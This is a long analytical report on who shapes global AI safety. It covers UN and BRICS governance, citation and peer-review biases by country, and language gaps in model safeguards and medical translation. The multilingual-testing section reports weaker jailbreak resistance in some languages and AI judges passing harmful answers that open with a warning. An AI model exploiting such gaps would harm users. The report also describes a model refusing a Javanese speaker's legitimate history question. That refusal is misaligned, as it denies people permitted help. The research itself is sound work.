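In the same month, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia, met in Rio de Janeiro. They called for global AI governance with the United Nations at its core, respect for national laws and more help for developing countries.

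Both initiatives appeal to countries that dislike American dominance, but their claim to speak for the Global South is doubtful. Barbados and most African countries are not members of BRICS, and a South African official has objected to China's claim to belong to the Global South. BRICS members also have different interests, since China builds frontier models while Ethiopia has to buy or download them. Depending on its voting rules, an organisation based in Shanghai could give China more authority without giving Ethiopia much.

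### Whether a seat brings expertise

A delegate with a vote may still be unable to judge a technical claim. If a company tells a UN meeting that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, a delegation without specialists has to trust the company, the British institute or a friendly government. Many African delegations already attend technical talks with few advisers who know the subject, so more meetings alone could leave real authority with the countries that already have it.

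Official status helped the British government gain access to models and recruit experts. Segun and colleagues propose that Kenya use its place in the network of safety institutes in the same way, and this may work. But Britain is a rich country with a frontier laboratory in its capital, so it is a poor comparison for most of the 111 newcomers in Geneva.

The UN panel avoids the problem by making expertise a condition of membership. Its members can also explain the evidence to governments that lack specialists. But they cannot staff 193 delegations or test models for every country, which would take permanent jobs and computing power. The proposed fund could pay for some of these, but it has no donors.

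### Whether a government can speak for its people

The African agenda itself contains reasons to doubt that governments would represent all their people well. Activists in Uganda worry about facial recognition cameras, which the police say led to more than 836 arrests. The Nigerian government reportedly asked Twitter for access to delete posts it disliked. If these governments helped write global rules on surveillance, the rules might protect the governments better than their critics. Governments can also neglect minorities whose languages have few speakers, and tests in the main national language would not show how a model treats those minorities.

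The United States has more safety researchers than any other country, and many of them work on a threat that its president calls a hoax. An American vote at the UN would therefore also represent the country's researchers poorly.

Supporters of the UN can point out that panel members do not take instructions from their governments, and that companies, researchers and campaign groups can join the Dialogue. They can also ask who else would represent Ugandans, since neither a laboratory in San Francisco nor a grantmaker answers to Ugandan voters. This reply works well for Barbados, where voters can remove a government that negotiates badly. It is much weaker for countries without fair elections, which is one reason independent local researchers are worth having even where the state has a seat.

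### Whether many governments can act in time

Negotiations among many governments have been slow, which is discouraging for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. UN negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone on for over a decade, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit governments extended them to 2028. The medicines case that Abungu and colleagues count as a success was slow too. Governments adopted the patent rules in 1994, confirmed the public health exceptions in 2001, and only in August 2003 agreed how countries without drug factories could import cheap copies. During those years, AIDS was killing large numbers of people in southern Africa.

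The UN's work on AI has moved faster than that, but much more slowly than the technology. Guterres set up an advisory body in 2023, governments agreed on a mandate in 2024, the Assembly created the panel in 2025, and the panel reported in 2026. If a framework follows by November 2027, the whole process will have taken about four years. Britain, acting with a few companies, went from announcing a taskforce to a promise of early access in about two months.

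Small groups are quicker partly because they leave out the people who might object, so their rules may fail to cover places a developer could move to avoid them, as Abungu and colleagues warned. An agreement among many countries can also start small, with common terms and shared reports of serious accidents, which would be useful even if the harder negotiations dragged on. The UN is better suited to that work than to responding to emergencies. If a model escaped tomorrow, the governments with technical staff and direct contact with its developer would have to act first.

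### Where the two versions conflict

Researchers and diplomats who hold this view often support the same proposals, but achieving what one group wants could leave the other's complaint unresolved. Excellent safety laboratories in Nairobi and Delhi would give the researchers much of what they want, even if Kenya and India had no vote on the rules. A strong UN agreement could satisfy the diplomats while nearly all the experts remained in California and London.

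They can also want opposite things. Abungu and colleagues proposed monitoring large training runs and making some kinds of AI development more expensive. In Bridgetown, participants called for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools would be far too small to train a frontier model, so the two proposals are initially compatible. But a pool with enough computing power to adapt a model to Yoruba probably also has enough to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Someone would have to supervise the pool's users, and governments that had fought for cheap access might be reluctant to do so.

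A region's population matters differently in each version of this view. Africa's 1.4 billion people are a good reason to study how AI affects them and to expect many talented researchers among them. But in the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, so Africa has 54 of the 193 votes, while India, with about as many people, has one. An Indian who wanted influence in proportion to population would find the Assembly almost as unsatisfactory as the present arrangement.

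The hardest case is a disagreement between a country's experts and its government. Imagine a researcher in Bengaluru finds a serious danger in a model that the Indian government is promoting abroad. Other countries should listen to her if authority comes from expertise, but if it comes from representation, the Indian delegation speaks for India and may prefer not to mention her results. She could still publish them, and one of the panel's members might take them up. But she would be relying on her reputation among other researchers, and most of their specialist organisations are still in the USA and the UK, the countries that the diplomats wanted to depend on less.

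## Whether citations and the English language reward location or quality

A researcher without an official post relies on her reputation, which comes largely from citations. People who think that authority depends on laboratories, money and access usually regard such a reputation as earned. In their view, papers from Stanford or Google get more citations because researchers there do better work, helped by better tools and colleagues. Critics answer that a Stanford affiliation attracts readers by itself, and that an equally good paper from Bengaluru would get fewer citations.

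Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) make a version of the critics' case in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, arguing that wealth tends to produce more wealth and that AI research follows the same pattern. For example, when technology companies open laboratories abroad, they often buy local start-ups or work with universities that are already strong, which can leave other places further behind.

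Both sides could be partly right. A good university attracts good researchers, and its name may then bring readers to their weaker papers too.

### How a small lead in readers grows

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of recognition to bring further recognition. Suppose two equally good papers on the same problem appear in the same month, one from Berkeley and one from Pune. The Berkeley paper has 400 readers in its first year and the Pune paper has 100, because the Berkeley authors know more people. If 5% of readers cite each paper, the Berkeley paper gets 20 citations and the Pune paper gets 5. If every citation brings 40 new readers the following year, the papers get 40 and 10 citations in the second year and 80 and 20 in the third.

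After three years, the Berkeley paper has 140 citations and the Pune paper has 35. The gap has grown from 15 citations to 105, although readers found the two papers equally useful. A list of highly cited articles might include the first but not the second.

*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1965 analysis by Derek de Solla Price, who found that papers with more early citations tend to get more later. But better papers may also get more early citations, so Price's finding alone cannot show whether later citations result from quality or a head start.

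### What part of each country's articles is highly cited

Large countries have more highly cited articles partly because they publish more. Dividing ETO's count of highly cited AI safety articles by its count of all AI safety articles removes that effect.

| Country | Highly cited articles, 2019–2024 | Proportion | Average citations, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 230 of 1,186 | 19.4% | 50.9 |
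| Canada | 209 of 1,486 | 14.1% | 39.8 |
| United States | 1,643 of 11,829 | 13.9% | 48.1 |
| China | 916 of 6,772 | 13.5% | 35.5 |
| United Kingdom | 313 of 2,471 | 12.7% | 37.8 |
| Germany | 264 of 2,588 | 10.2% | 32.3 |
| Italy | 100 of 1,047 | 9.6% | 25.5 |
| India | 100 of 2,327 | 4.3% | 13.0 |

By definition, about 10% of articles worldwide are in the highly cited top tenth. The proportions for the United States and China are almost equal. If American articles had reached the top tenth only as often as Chinese ones, the United States would have about 1,600 highly cited articles instead of 1,643. Britain's proportion is slightly lower than both. Articles with an American or British address therefore have no obvious advantage over those with a Chinese one in reaching the top tenth, at least among articles with an English title or abstract.

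The averages in the last column favour the United States more, but they are harder to interpret. Chinese output grew much faster, so Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. The proportions largely avoid this problem because ETO compares each article with others from the same year.

Tsinghua University exceeds even the national figure, with about 25% of its AI safety articles highly cited, compared with 21% at Stanford and 20% at Carnegie Mellon. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 366 citations each, while Tsinghua's average 163. This gap could come from a difference in the papers' ages, or from cumulative advantage, which brings the most new citations to papers that are already well known.

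India's proportion is the lowest in the table, and language is unlikely to be the main reason, because Indian universities mostly do research in English. Indian output has grown so quickly that many of the authors must be new to the subject. The low proportion could mean either that these new authors do weaker work or that they do good work that few people know about.

Citations also depend on topic. A paper on tricking chatbots has a larger potential readership than one on faulty sensors in factory robots, and some countries may do more work on popular topics. Joint articles complicate the comparison further because they count for each co-author's country. Across science, international articles tend to get more citations, and most countries, especially those with fewer resources, have more impact when a partner abroad leads the work. Joint articles may therefore explain much of Australia's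 high figure. Australia has the highest proportion here, but McAleese's list includes no specialist organisation with its main office there, so a high proportion does not guarantee authority.

### Comparing papers on similar subjects

A fairer comparison would look at papers on the same subjects. One analysis did this for nearly 20 million papers in about 150 fields, published from 1980 to 2012. For each pair of countries, it measured how often one cited the other and how similarly their abstracts were worded. If Brazilian and American researchers write about the same things in the same terms, one would expect others to cite them about equally. The analysis put both measures on a common scale and subtracted similarity from citations. A country with a positive result was overcited, meaning it had more citations than the content of its papers would predict.

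The United States was by far the most overcited country. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were overcited too, while most countries were undercited. The gap between the leading scientific countries and the rest widened over the period.

These results favour the critics, but similar wording does not mean equal quality, since a careful experiment and a careless one can have almost the same abstract. The data also stop in 2012, before most research on AI safety. However, China was undercited in the 1980s and overcited by the 2000s, so a country can apparently escape the disadvantage, though China did so with a very large research system whose members can cite each other.

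Rungta and colleagues studied language technology, a field much closer to AI safety. They used a program to find the authors' countries for about 70,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an online archive. The program was completely right for 84.5% of a sample of 1,000 papers. They then counted how often papers in the archive cited each other.

The median American paper had more citations than the venue's median at all 13 conferences and journals compared. The median British paper did at 10 of the 13, and the median Chinese and Indian papers did at none. The gap also appeared within subjects. In sentiment analysis, which detects opinions in text, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations, while 65 Chinese papers had a median of 4.

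If papers at the same venue are about equally good, this is strong evidence that location matters. But reviewers only set a minimum standard, and some accepted papers are much better than others. The comparison also combined papers from different years, so a country that started publishing heavily only recently would have newer papers and therefore fewer citations, even without bias.

Rungta and colleagues did not test the causes. The gap between the most and least cited of the ten leading countries grew from about 3.5 citations per paper in the first year or two to about 23 after 15 years, which fits the example of Berkeley and Pune. However, only papers at least 15 years old count toward the second figure, so the two figures describe different sets of papers. A paper's own country was also usually the largest source of its citations, which helps any country with many researchers, including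 China.

### When reviewers can see who wrote a paper

Conference reviewers judge a paper before anyone can cite it in its published form. Most large AI conferences hide the authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online first, so a reviewer can find out who wrote them. Researchers can therefore compare papers whose authors were easy to identify with papers whose authors were not.

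Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied more than 18,000 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, based mainly on a university ranking. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.050 points per tier for papers with no public version before the decision, and by 0.071 points per tier for papers that had appeared online before review.

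The gap between the bottom and top tiers was therefore about 0.45 points when authors were hidden and 0.64 when they were identifiable. About 70% of the advantage of prestigious institutions remained when reviewers could not easily look up the authors. Better work is the simplest explanation for that part, although reviewers may sometimes guess where a paper comes from. The other 0.19 points could be a reward for the institution's name. That is a small amount, but reputation had the strongest effect near the acceptance borderline, where small differences matter most.

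Authors choose whether to post early, so the two groups of papers may differ in other ways. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues asked five AI models to rate 600 of the submissions, changing only the description of the author. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher rather than a little-known one. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but some leading conferences now let reviewers use such models, so the bias could affect real decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a randomised trial involving human editors at a leading economics journal, where hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people at top-ranked institutions.

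Prestige is distinct from location, since a prestigious university can be in Beijing or Singapore. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined the two separately in 31,711 submissions to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. It focused on 10,416 borderline papers, for which the reviewers' scores did not settle the outcome and a senior organiser had to decide.

Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were slightly less likely to be accepted. Papers from non-Western countries had no such disadvantage overall. But when an early online version revealed who wrote them, non-Western papers had an acceptance rate 2.6 percentage points lower than Western papers with the same scores. When no early version did so, their rate was 1.8 points higher. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive, because it was not part of their main planned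 tests and authors choose whether to post early versions.

Their data on later citations weaken the critics' case. Accepted non-Western papers got slightly more citations than Western papers with the same scores. The difference was 0.045 standard deviations, so if one picked a paper from each group at random, the non-Western one would have more citations roughly 51% of the time. A large penalty for location should have left the non-Western papers with fewer citations.

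Critics can still reply that if reviewers score non-Western papers unfairly low, a non-Western paper with the same score as a Western one is the better paper and should get clearly more citations. A penalty in citations could then cancel much of that advantage. The non-Western group also includes China, so a good result for Tsinghua could hide a bad one for universities in Kenya or Bangladesh.

### The cost of working in a second language

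Language can hold researchers back long before peer review. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. They compared native English speakers from Britain and Nigeria with scientists from countries where English proficiency is moderate (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) or low (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal).

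| Measure | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a paper in English | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk in English | – | 94% | 38% |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often had to improve the English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

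The figures for reading, writing and rejection describe people who had published only one paper in English. For some of them, the extra reading alone could take up to 19 working days a year. The non-native speakers estimated that they would need less time in their own language than native speakers need in English, so they do not seem to be slower in general.

All the figures are self-reported, and it is not obvious why people from countries with weaker English should lose less time on writing and talks. The survey also includes only people who had published in English, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before doing so. Environmental science is a different field from AI safety, but newcomers to AI safety also have to read papers, forum posts and course material mostly in English.

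Writing tools might have removed much of this disadvantage. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, tested this with 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2024. They counted the sentences in which reviewers criticised or praised the writing, and compared papers by whether their authors worked in countries whose students usually need an English test to enter an American university.

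Reviewers were significantly harder on the writing of authors from those countries, even after Lepp and Smith allowed for the reviewers' other criticisms, such as a lack of novelty. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed this only a little. Interviews with 14 people involved in the conference suggest one reason is that some reviewers had begun to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that the author was not a native speaker, and some authors were removing such signs from their papers.

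Lepp and Smith call the pattern bias, but they measured the reviewers' comments and not the clarity of the papers, so some papers may have been harder to read. People also disagree about whether clear English is part of a paper's quality. An official who wants to copy a safety test needs instructions they can follow, so clarity has some practical value. However, an editor can fix bad English in a few days without changing how well the test works.

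### Who can attend the conferences

Conferences are one way for a paper to reach its first few hundred readers, but many researchers cannot attend them. According to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), people in some countries have had to wait more than two years for an American visa interview, which is longer than it takes to write, submit and present a paper.

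NeurIPS, the largest of the main AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems. The site had room for about 500 people, or fewer than one person for every ten of the 5,290 papers accepted that year. For 2026, NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* lists Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so researchers who cannot enter the United States can try one of the other two cities. Language also keeps some researchers away, and in the survey by Amano and colleagues, about 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided English-language conferences for this reason.

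China has become a major force at NeurIPS despite these barriers. Tsinghua was the most common affiliation on accepted papers in 2025, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The article also cites a study which found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had a degree from a Chinese university. Citation tables credit their work to the United States, so part of the American lead comes from researchers educated in China.

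A region with many authors does not necessarily control what gets published. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) analysed 13 years of data from 13 conferences on computer systems, a neighbouring field. On most of the committees that select papers, Asian researchers held a smaller share of the places than their share of the papers. This may change as more of them become senior, since committees usually recruit experienced people.

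### Forum posts, company reports and papers in Chinese

Citation counts miss some of the most influential writing on AI safety. A forum post can start a new line of research, and a company's safety report on a new model can set off a debate among governments. Because ETO leaves out most such writing, its figures probably understate American influence.

They also understate research in other languages. Lepp and Smith report that the two best-known journal indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, leave out more than 25,000 journals, nearly half of which publish in more than one language. ETO's figure of 13.5% for China covers only the research that Chinese authors made visible in English. A researcher who publishes only in Chinese may be well known in Beijing and have no citations in these tables. The two omissions skew the figures in opposite directions, and the figures cannot show which is larger.

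Translation could fill part of the gap, and some already happens in both directions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is available in Chinese. Concordia AI in Beijing publishes reports in English on Chinese safety research, and a Georgetown University centre translates Chinese documents on AI policy.

The need for translation is much less evenly shared. Most Chinese AI researchers can read an American paper in English, though it may take them longer. Few American or British researchers can read a paper in Chinese, so they depend on a translator or on Chinese authors who write in English. Software can now produce a usable translation in minutes, but a reader in London first has to know that the paper exists and have some reason to think it worth reading, which again usually comes from reputation.

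### A test that could settle the question

None of these studies measures the quality of AI safety papers independently of citations and of reviewers who might know the authors. A better test would use perhaps 200 pairs of papers. Each pair would have one paper from the United States or Britain and one from a country such as India, China or Brazil, on the same topic and from the same year. An editor would put both into equally fluent English and remove the names, addresses and acknowledgements. Specialists from several countries would then rate how sound and useful each paper was.

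If the specialists rated the two groups of papers equally but the American and British papers had far more citations, the critics would be right that location attracts recognition. If they preferred the American and British papers by about as much as the citations suggest, most of the recognition would be earned.

The specialists might recognise famous papers, so the organisers would have to ask which ones they recognised and exclude those ratings. The organisers should also include papers that conferences rejected, because a sample of only accepted papers would hide any unfairness in the selection. Choosing the specialists would be harder, because if they all came from the founding community in Berkeley and Oxford, they might prefer papers written in its style. Some should therefore come from neighbouring subjects such as software reliability.

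A second experiment could measure the effect of the address alone by showing different people the same paper under different institutions' names. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) used this design with AI models as reviewers, attributing papers to authors at institutions such as MIT or Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. A version with human readers would show whether people who cite and fund AI safety research react to the address the same way. India would be especially useful to include in both experiments because its researchers mostly work in English but have the lowest proportion of highly cited articles among the countries compared here.

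## Whether risks and safeguards differ from one region to another

Overlooking research from outside the USA and the UK can leave dangers unnoticed, as well as being unfair to its authors. A researcher in Addis Ababa may speak a language in which a model fails and know the clinics where people act on its answers, and so notice dangers that a colleague in London would miss. Critics of the imbalance often combine the claim that safeguards developed mainly in English protect people elsewhere less well with the claim that people elsewhere rank the risks of AI differently. These claims need separate evidence, since a Kenyan could be less well protected than a Briton and still rank the risks in the same way.

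### Why a safeguard can weaken in another language

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check questions and answers. Both safeguards depend on understanding what the user wrote. A model learns a language from text, and the World Bank (2026) pointed out in *How well does AI speak your language?* that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented online. A model that only partly understands a question in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, may not recognize that the question is dangerous or that the person asking needs urgent medical care.

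Human feedback adds to the problem. If the raters who compare a model's answers work mostly in English, the model mostly learns to refuse harmful requests in English. Only some of this carries over to other languages, because models tend to handle sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, but not completely. Companies send some of the comparison work to Kenya, but a Kenyan who compares answers in English teaches a model little about Kiswahili. The raters' backgrounds may matter too. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a post by someone who builds language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers, argues that what models learn about mental distress from Western data is often wrong for West Africa.

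Developers fix the faults that their tests reveal, so a company that tests only in English will not discover that its model gives bad advice in Telugu, and may release it in India with confidence. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments support multilingual datasets, research and greater transparency. If companies disclosed which languages they had tested, a hospital in Hyderabad could at least find out whether Telugu was one of them.

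### Joint tests by government institutes

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said the pilot was meant to teach them how to test together. Its multilingual part covered 14 languages but measured general ability, not safety.

Singapore then led a larger exercise on safeguards, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

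The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model break its own rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. People then judged each answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not disclose which was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of their English results. The choice of model therefore made about as much difference as the choice of language.

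Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. On privacy, however, the best of the other languages beat English by about 8% on one model and 14% on the other.

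The institutes also used a third AI model to judge the answers, which is much cheaper than employing people. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. When the verdicts differed, the answer had usually opened with a warning and then given harmful information. For example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge accepted this answer because it contained a warning, but the human judge rejected it. A developer who relied on the AI judge would probably overestimate the model's safety.

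Literal translation caused other problems. One Telugu prompt, translated from a set written in Japan, asked whether a man living in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, which few Telugu speakers would ask. The model replied with incoherent text about a film star. The reply didn't reveal private information or help anyone commit a crime, but it was useless as an answer.

These scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is in today's best models. Both models date from 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) first reported the exercise in February 2025. Most of the scores also come from a single run with few human judges.

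More recent publications still describe a gap. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) discusses a test of 3,150 translated prompts in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and reports stark differences in open models such as Llama and Qwen. More surprisingly, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, acknowledged in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can become less effective outside English, especially in languages with little available text.

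The forum was writing about weapons and cyberattacks, so even the companies consider language relevant to catastrophic risks. A safeguard that is weak in Javanese is also a danger outside Java, because a person anywhere can use a model in any language.

Companies cannot solve the problem by making models refuse more often in these languages. Lucas (2026) describes a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia. The system refuses to help, but it gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer to the same question. The example comes from research published in 2024, so newer models may do better. Still, about 83 million people speak Javanese, and more refusals would make a model less useful to them without necessarily making it safer.

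### The UN panel on local languages

In its first report, in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel warned that errors in machine translation can affect diagnoses and treatment. It also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models.

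In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised shorter papers on particular subjects. One of these emphasises the value of testing in local languages, Berliner Zeitung reported during the Bridgetown summit. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member at the University of Pretoria, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, for example. He added that more than 1,000 languages have a basis for catching up, which is encouraging, but several thousand others may not.

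Marivate's remarks, made after the joint tests, suggest that the gap has lasted. But they concern how well models perform, which is not quite the same as how well safeguards work. Whether a model refuses to explain how to make a poison need not depend on how well it writes Yoruba. In medicine, performance and safeguards are harder to separate, because a badly worded answer can itself cause injury.

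### Medical mistranslations in Tigrinya

The most widely repeated examples come from Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes the site's report that machine translation into Tigrinya turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Digital Trends repeated two of these examples in an article about chatbots.

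The same three errors appear in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025). They tested Google Translate, not a chatbot, by translating 500 English sentences into both Tigrinya and Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization web pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge instructions. Native speakers rated each translation's accuracy and the danger of any errors, and a doctor who spoke both languages checked their ratings.

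Across the two languages, 46.6% of the hospital sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences lost some of their meaning. In each language, more than 17% of the mistranslated hospital sentences could have put a patient at high risk. Some errors reversed the advice, as when "strict non-weight bearing", an instruction to keep weight off an injured limb, became "strict weight bearing". In Amharic, an instruction to take amoxicillin lost the name of the drug, and advice to "wean down" a medicine became advice to cut off breasts.

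These percentages do not apply to medical translation in general. Nigatu and colleagues wanted a wide variety of errors, so they included sentences whose meaning changed when translated into the other language and back. They also chose sentences by the number of medical terms they contained. A random sample would probably contain fewer serious errors.

In a smaller pilot, only 6% of translations into Arabic were inadequate. Arabic is related to both Tigrinya and Amharic, so grammar is probably not the main obstacle to translating into those two languages. Google's system has far more Arabic text to learn from, including medical text.

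Nigatu and colleagues also tried two fixes that left Google Translate unchanged. In one, an AI model simplified the English before translation. In the other, Google Translate translated the English into Arabic first, then from Arabic into the target language. The second method reduced the share of high-risk hospital sentences in Tigrinya by 6.8 percentage points. But both methods introduced new errors, and neither stopped "antibiotics" from becoming "insecticide" in Tigrinya. A list of correct medical terms might help more than another workaround, and someone who knows the language would have to write it.

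A made-up case shows how these errors could combine. A farm worker in the lowlands of northern Ethiopia has had a fever for two weeks. He asks a health app in Tigrinya what to do. The app translates his question into English, gets an answer from a chatbot and translates the answer back.

1. **Local knowledge.** Suppose the question reaches the chatbot intact. The chatbot suggests a bacterial infection, which would be a reasonable first guess in Boston. It does not mention kala-azar, a parasitic disease that occurs in parts of northern Ethiopia and usually kills people who go untreated.
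2. **Translation.** The chatbot advises him to see a doctor about antibiotics if the fever continues. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" becomes "insecticide" and "fever" becomes "coughing". Google Translate repeatedly made both mistakes in the study.
3. **The wrong answer.** He reads that he should ask about insecticide if his cough continues. He has no cough, so he stays at home.

An English-speaking tester would probably find the chatbot's answer cautious and sensible, but a Tigrinya-speaking nurse in the region would notice the insecticide at once and might also ask about kala-azar. A perfect translation would remove only the errors in the second step. A chatbot that wrote Tigrinya directly would avoid translating through English, but it might still lack the right medical words.

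*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a 2026 preprint, argues that developers validate medical AI almost exclusively in English, Chinese and other languages with plenty of text. It adds that existing multilingual tests rely on translated research questions and don't capture real clinical work.

### Do people elsewhere worry about different risks?

None of this shows what Ethiopians consider the greatest danger from AI. Someone who has received bad medical advice from a chatbot may still be more afraid of unemployment or war.

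Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that most international safety work deals with the capabilities of powerful models, while many of the harms in Africa come from the way institutions use AI. Her examples include credit scores that exclude people without formal jobs and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. A model could pass every test for deception or weapons knowledge and still cause such harm. She adds that people in countries with weaker institutions are less able to get a mistake corrected.

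Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and is on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, so she knows the subject well, but her article doesn't measure what Africans fear. She also reports that at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, a Pakistani delegate observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. That complaint is about power, and the delegate might still rank the risks exactly as an official in London does.

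Experts from the same continent also disagree. Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese member of the UN panel, told RFI that Africa's dependence on imported systems creates problems, especially bias (*AI Is Fuelling the 'Digital Colonisation' of Africa, Warns UN Scientist*). Abungu, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, urges African governments to pay attention to the most powerful models. Neither can speak for African opinion as a whole.

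For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in law, education and journalism across 24 countries. People in the Global South tended to use language models for more ambitious work and to feel more positive about them, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious. In places with too few lawyers or teachers, the models had begun to replace them. This can give people help they would otherwise lack, but it makes a bad answer more dangerous because there may be nobody to correct it. Those most exposed to this risk may therefore worry less about it than people elsewhere.

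Popken and Raman interviewed 56 people in 24 countries, only two or three per country on average, but large surveys of the public show a similar pattern. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, also from 2025, found large differences between rich countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

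General questions about trust and concern do not show which dangers people would put first. An American and a South Korean could both consider job losses the main risk and still differ in how much AI worries them overall.

### The survey of AI researchers

The largest recent survey of experts, *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), asked about specific worries. The team collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers posted on an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random sample of 99,516 to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, gave usable responses. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

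Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits balanced or outweighed its risks. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues assigned each answer up to three topics.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
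| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. But the narrow sense of AI safety covers more than extinction. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to 10.4%, or less if some answers fell under several topics. Some answers about malicious use would also count. The question allowed only one worry, so someone who named jobs may have been almost as worried about extinction.

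The survey is much less useful for comparing regions. Among respondents who gave their country of work, 29% worked in the European Union, 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues when they checked the British respondents, but they did not publish respondents' worries by country.

A full breakdown would not help much with most of the Global South. Only 714 respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those were in China or India. The other 286 or so were spread across 45 countries, an average of about six in each. The survey was also available only in English, and everyone invited had written papers in English, so a researcher in Dakar who works only in French could not have taken part.

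There is some evidence that researchers' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they rank risks. About 8% of women named bias as their main worry, twice the share of men. Of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. If that belief is more common in San Francisco than in Nairobi, researchers in the two cities may rank risks differently even if both cities face the same dangers.

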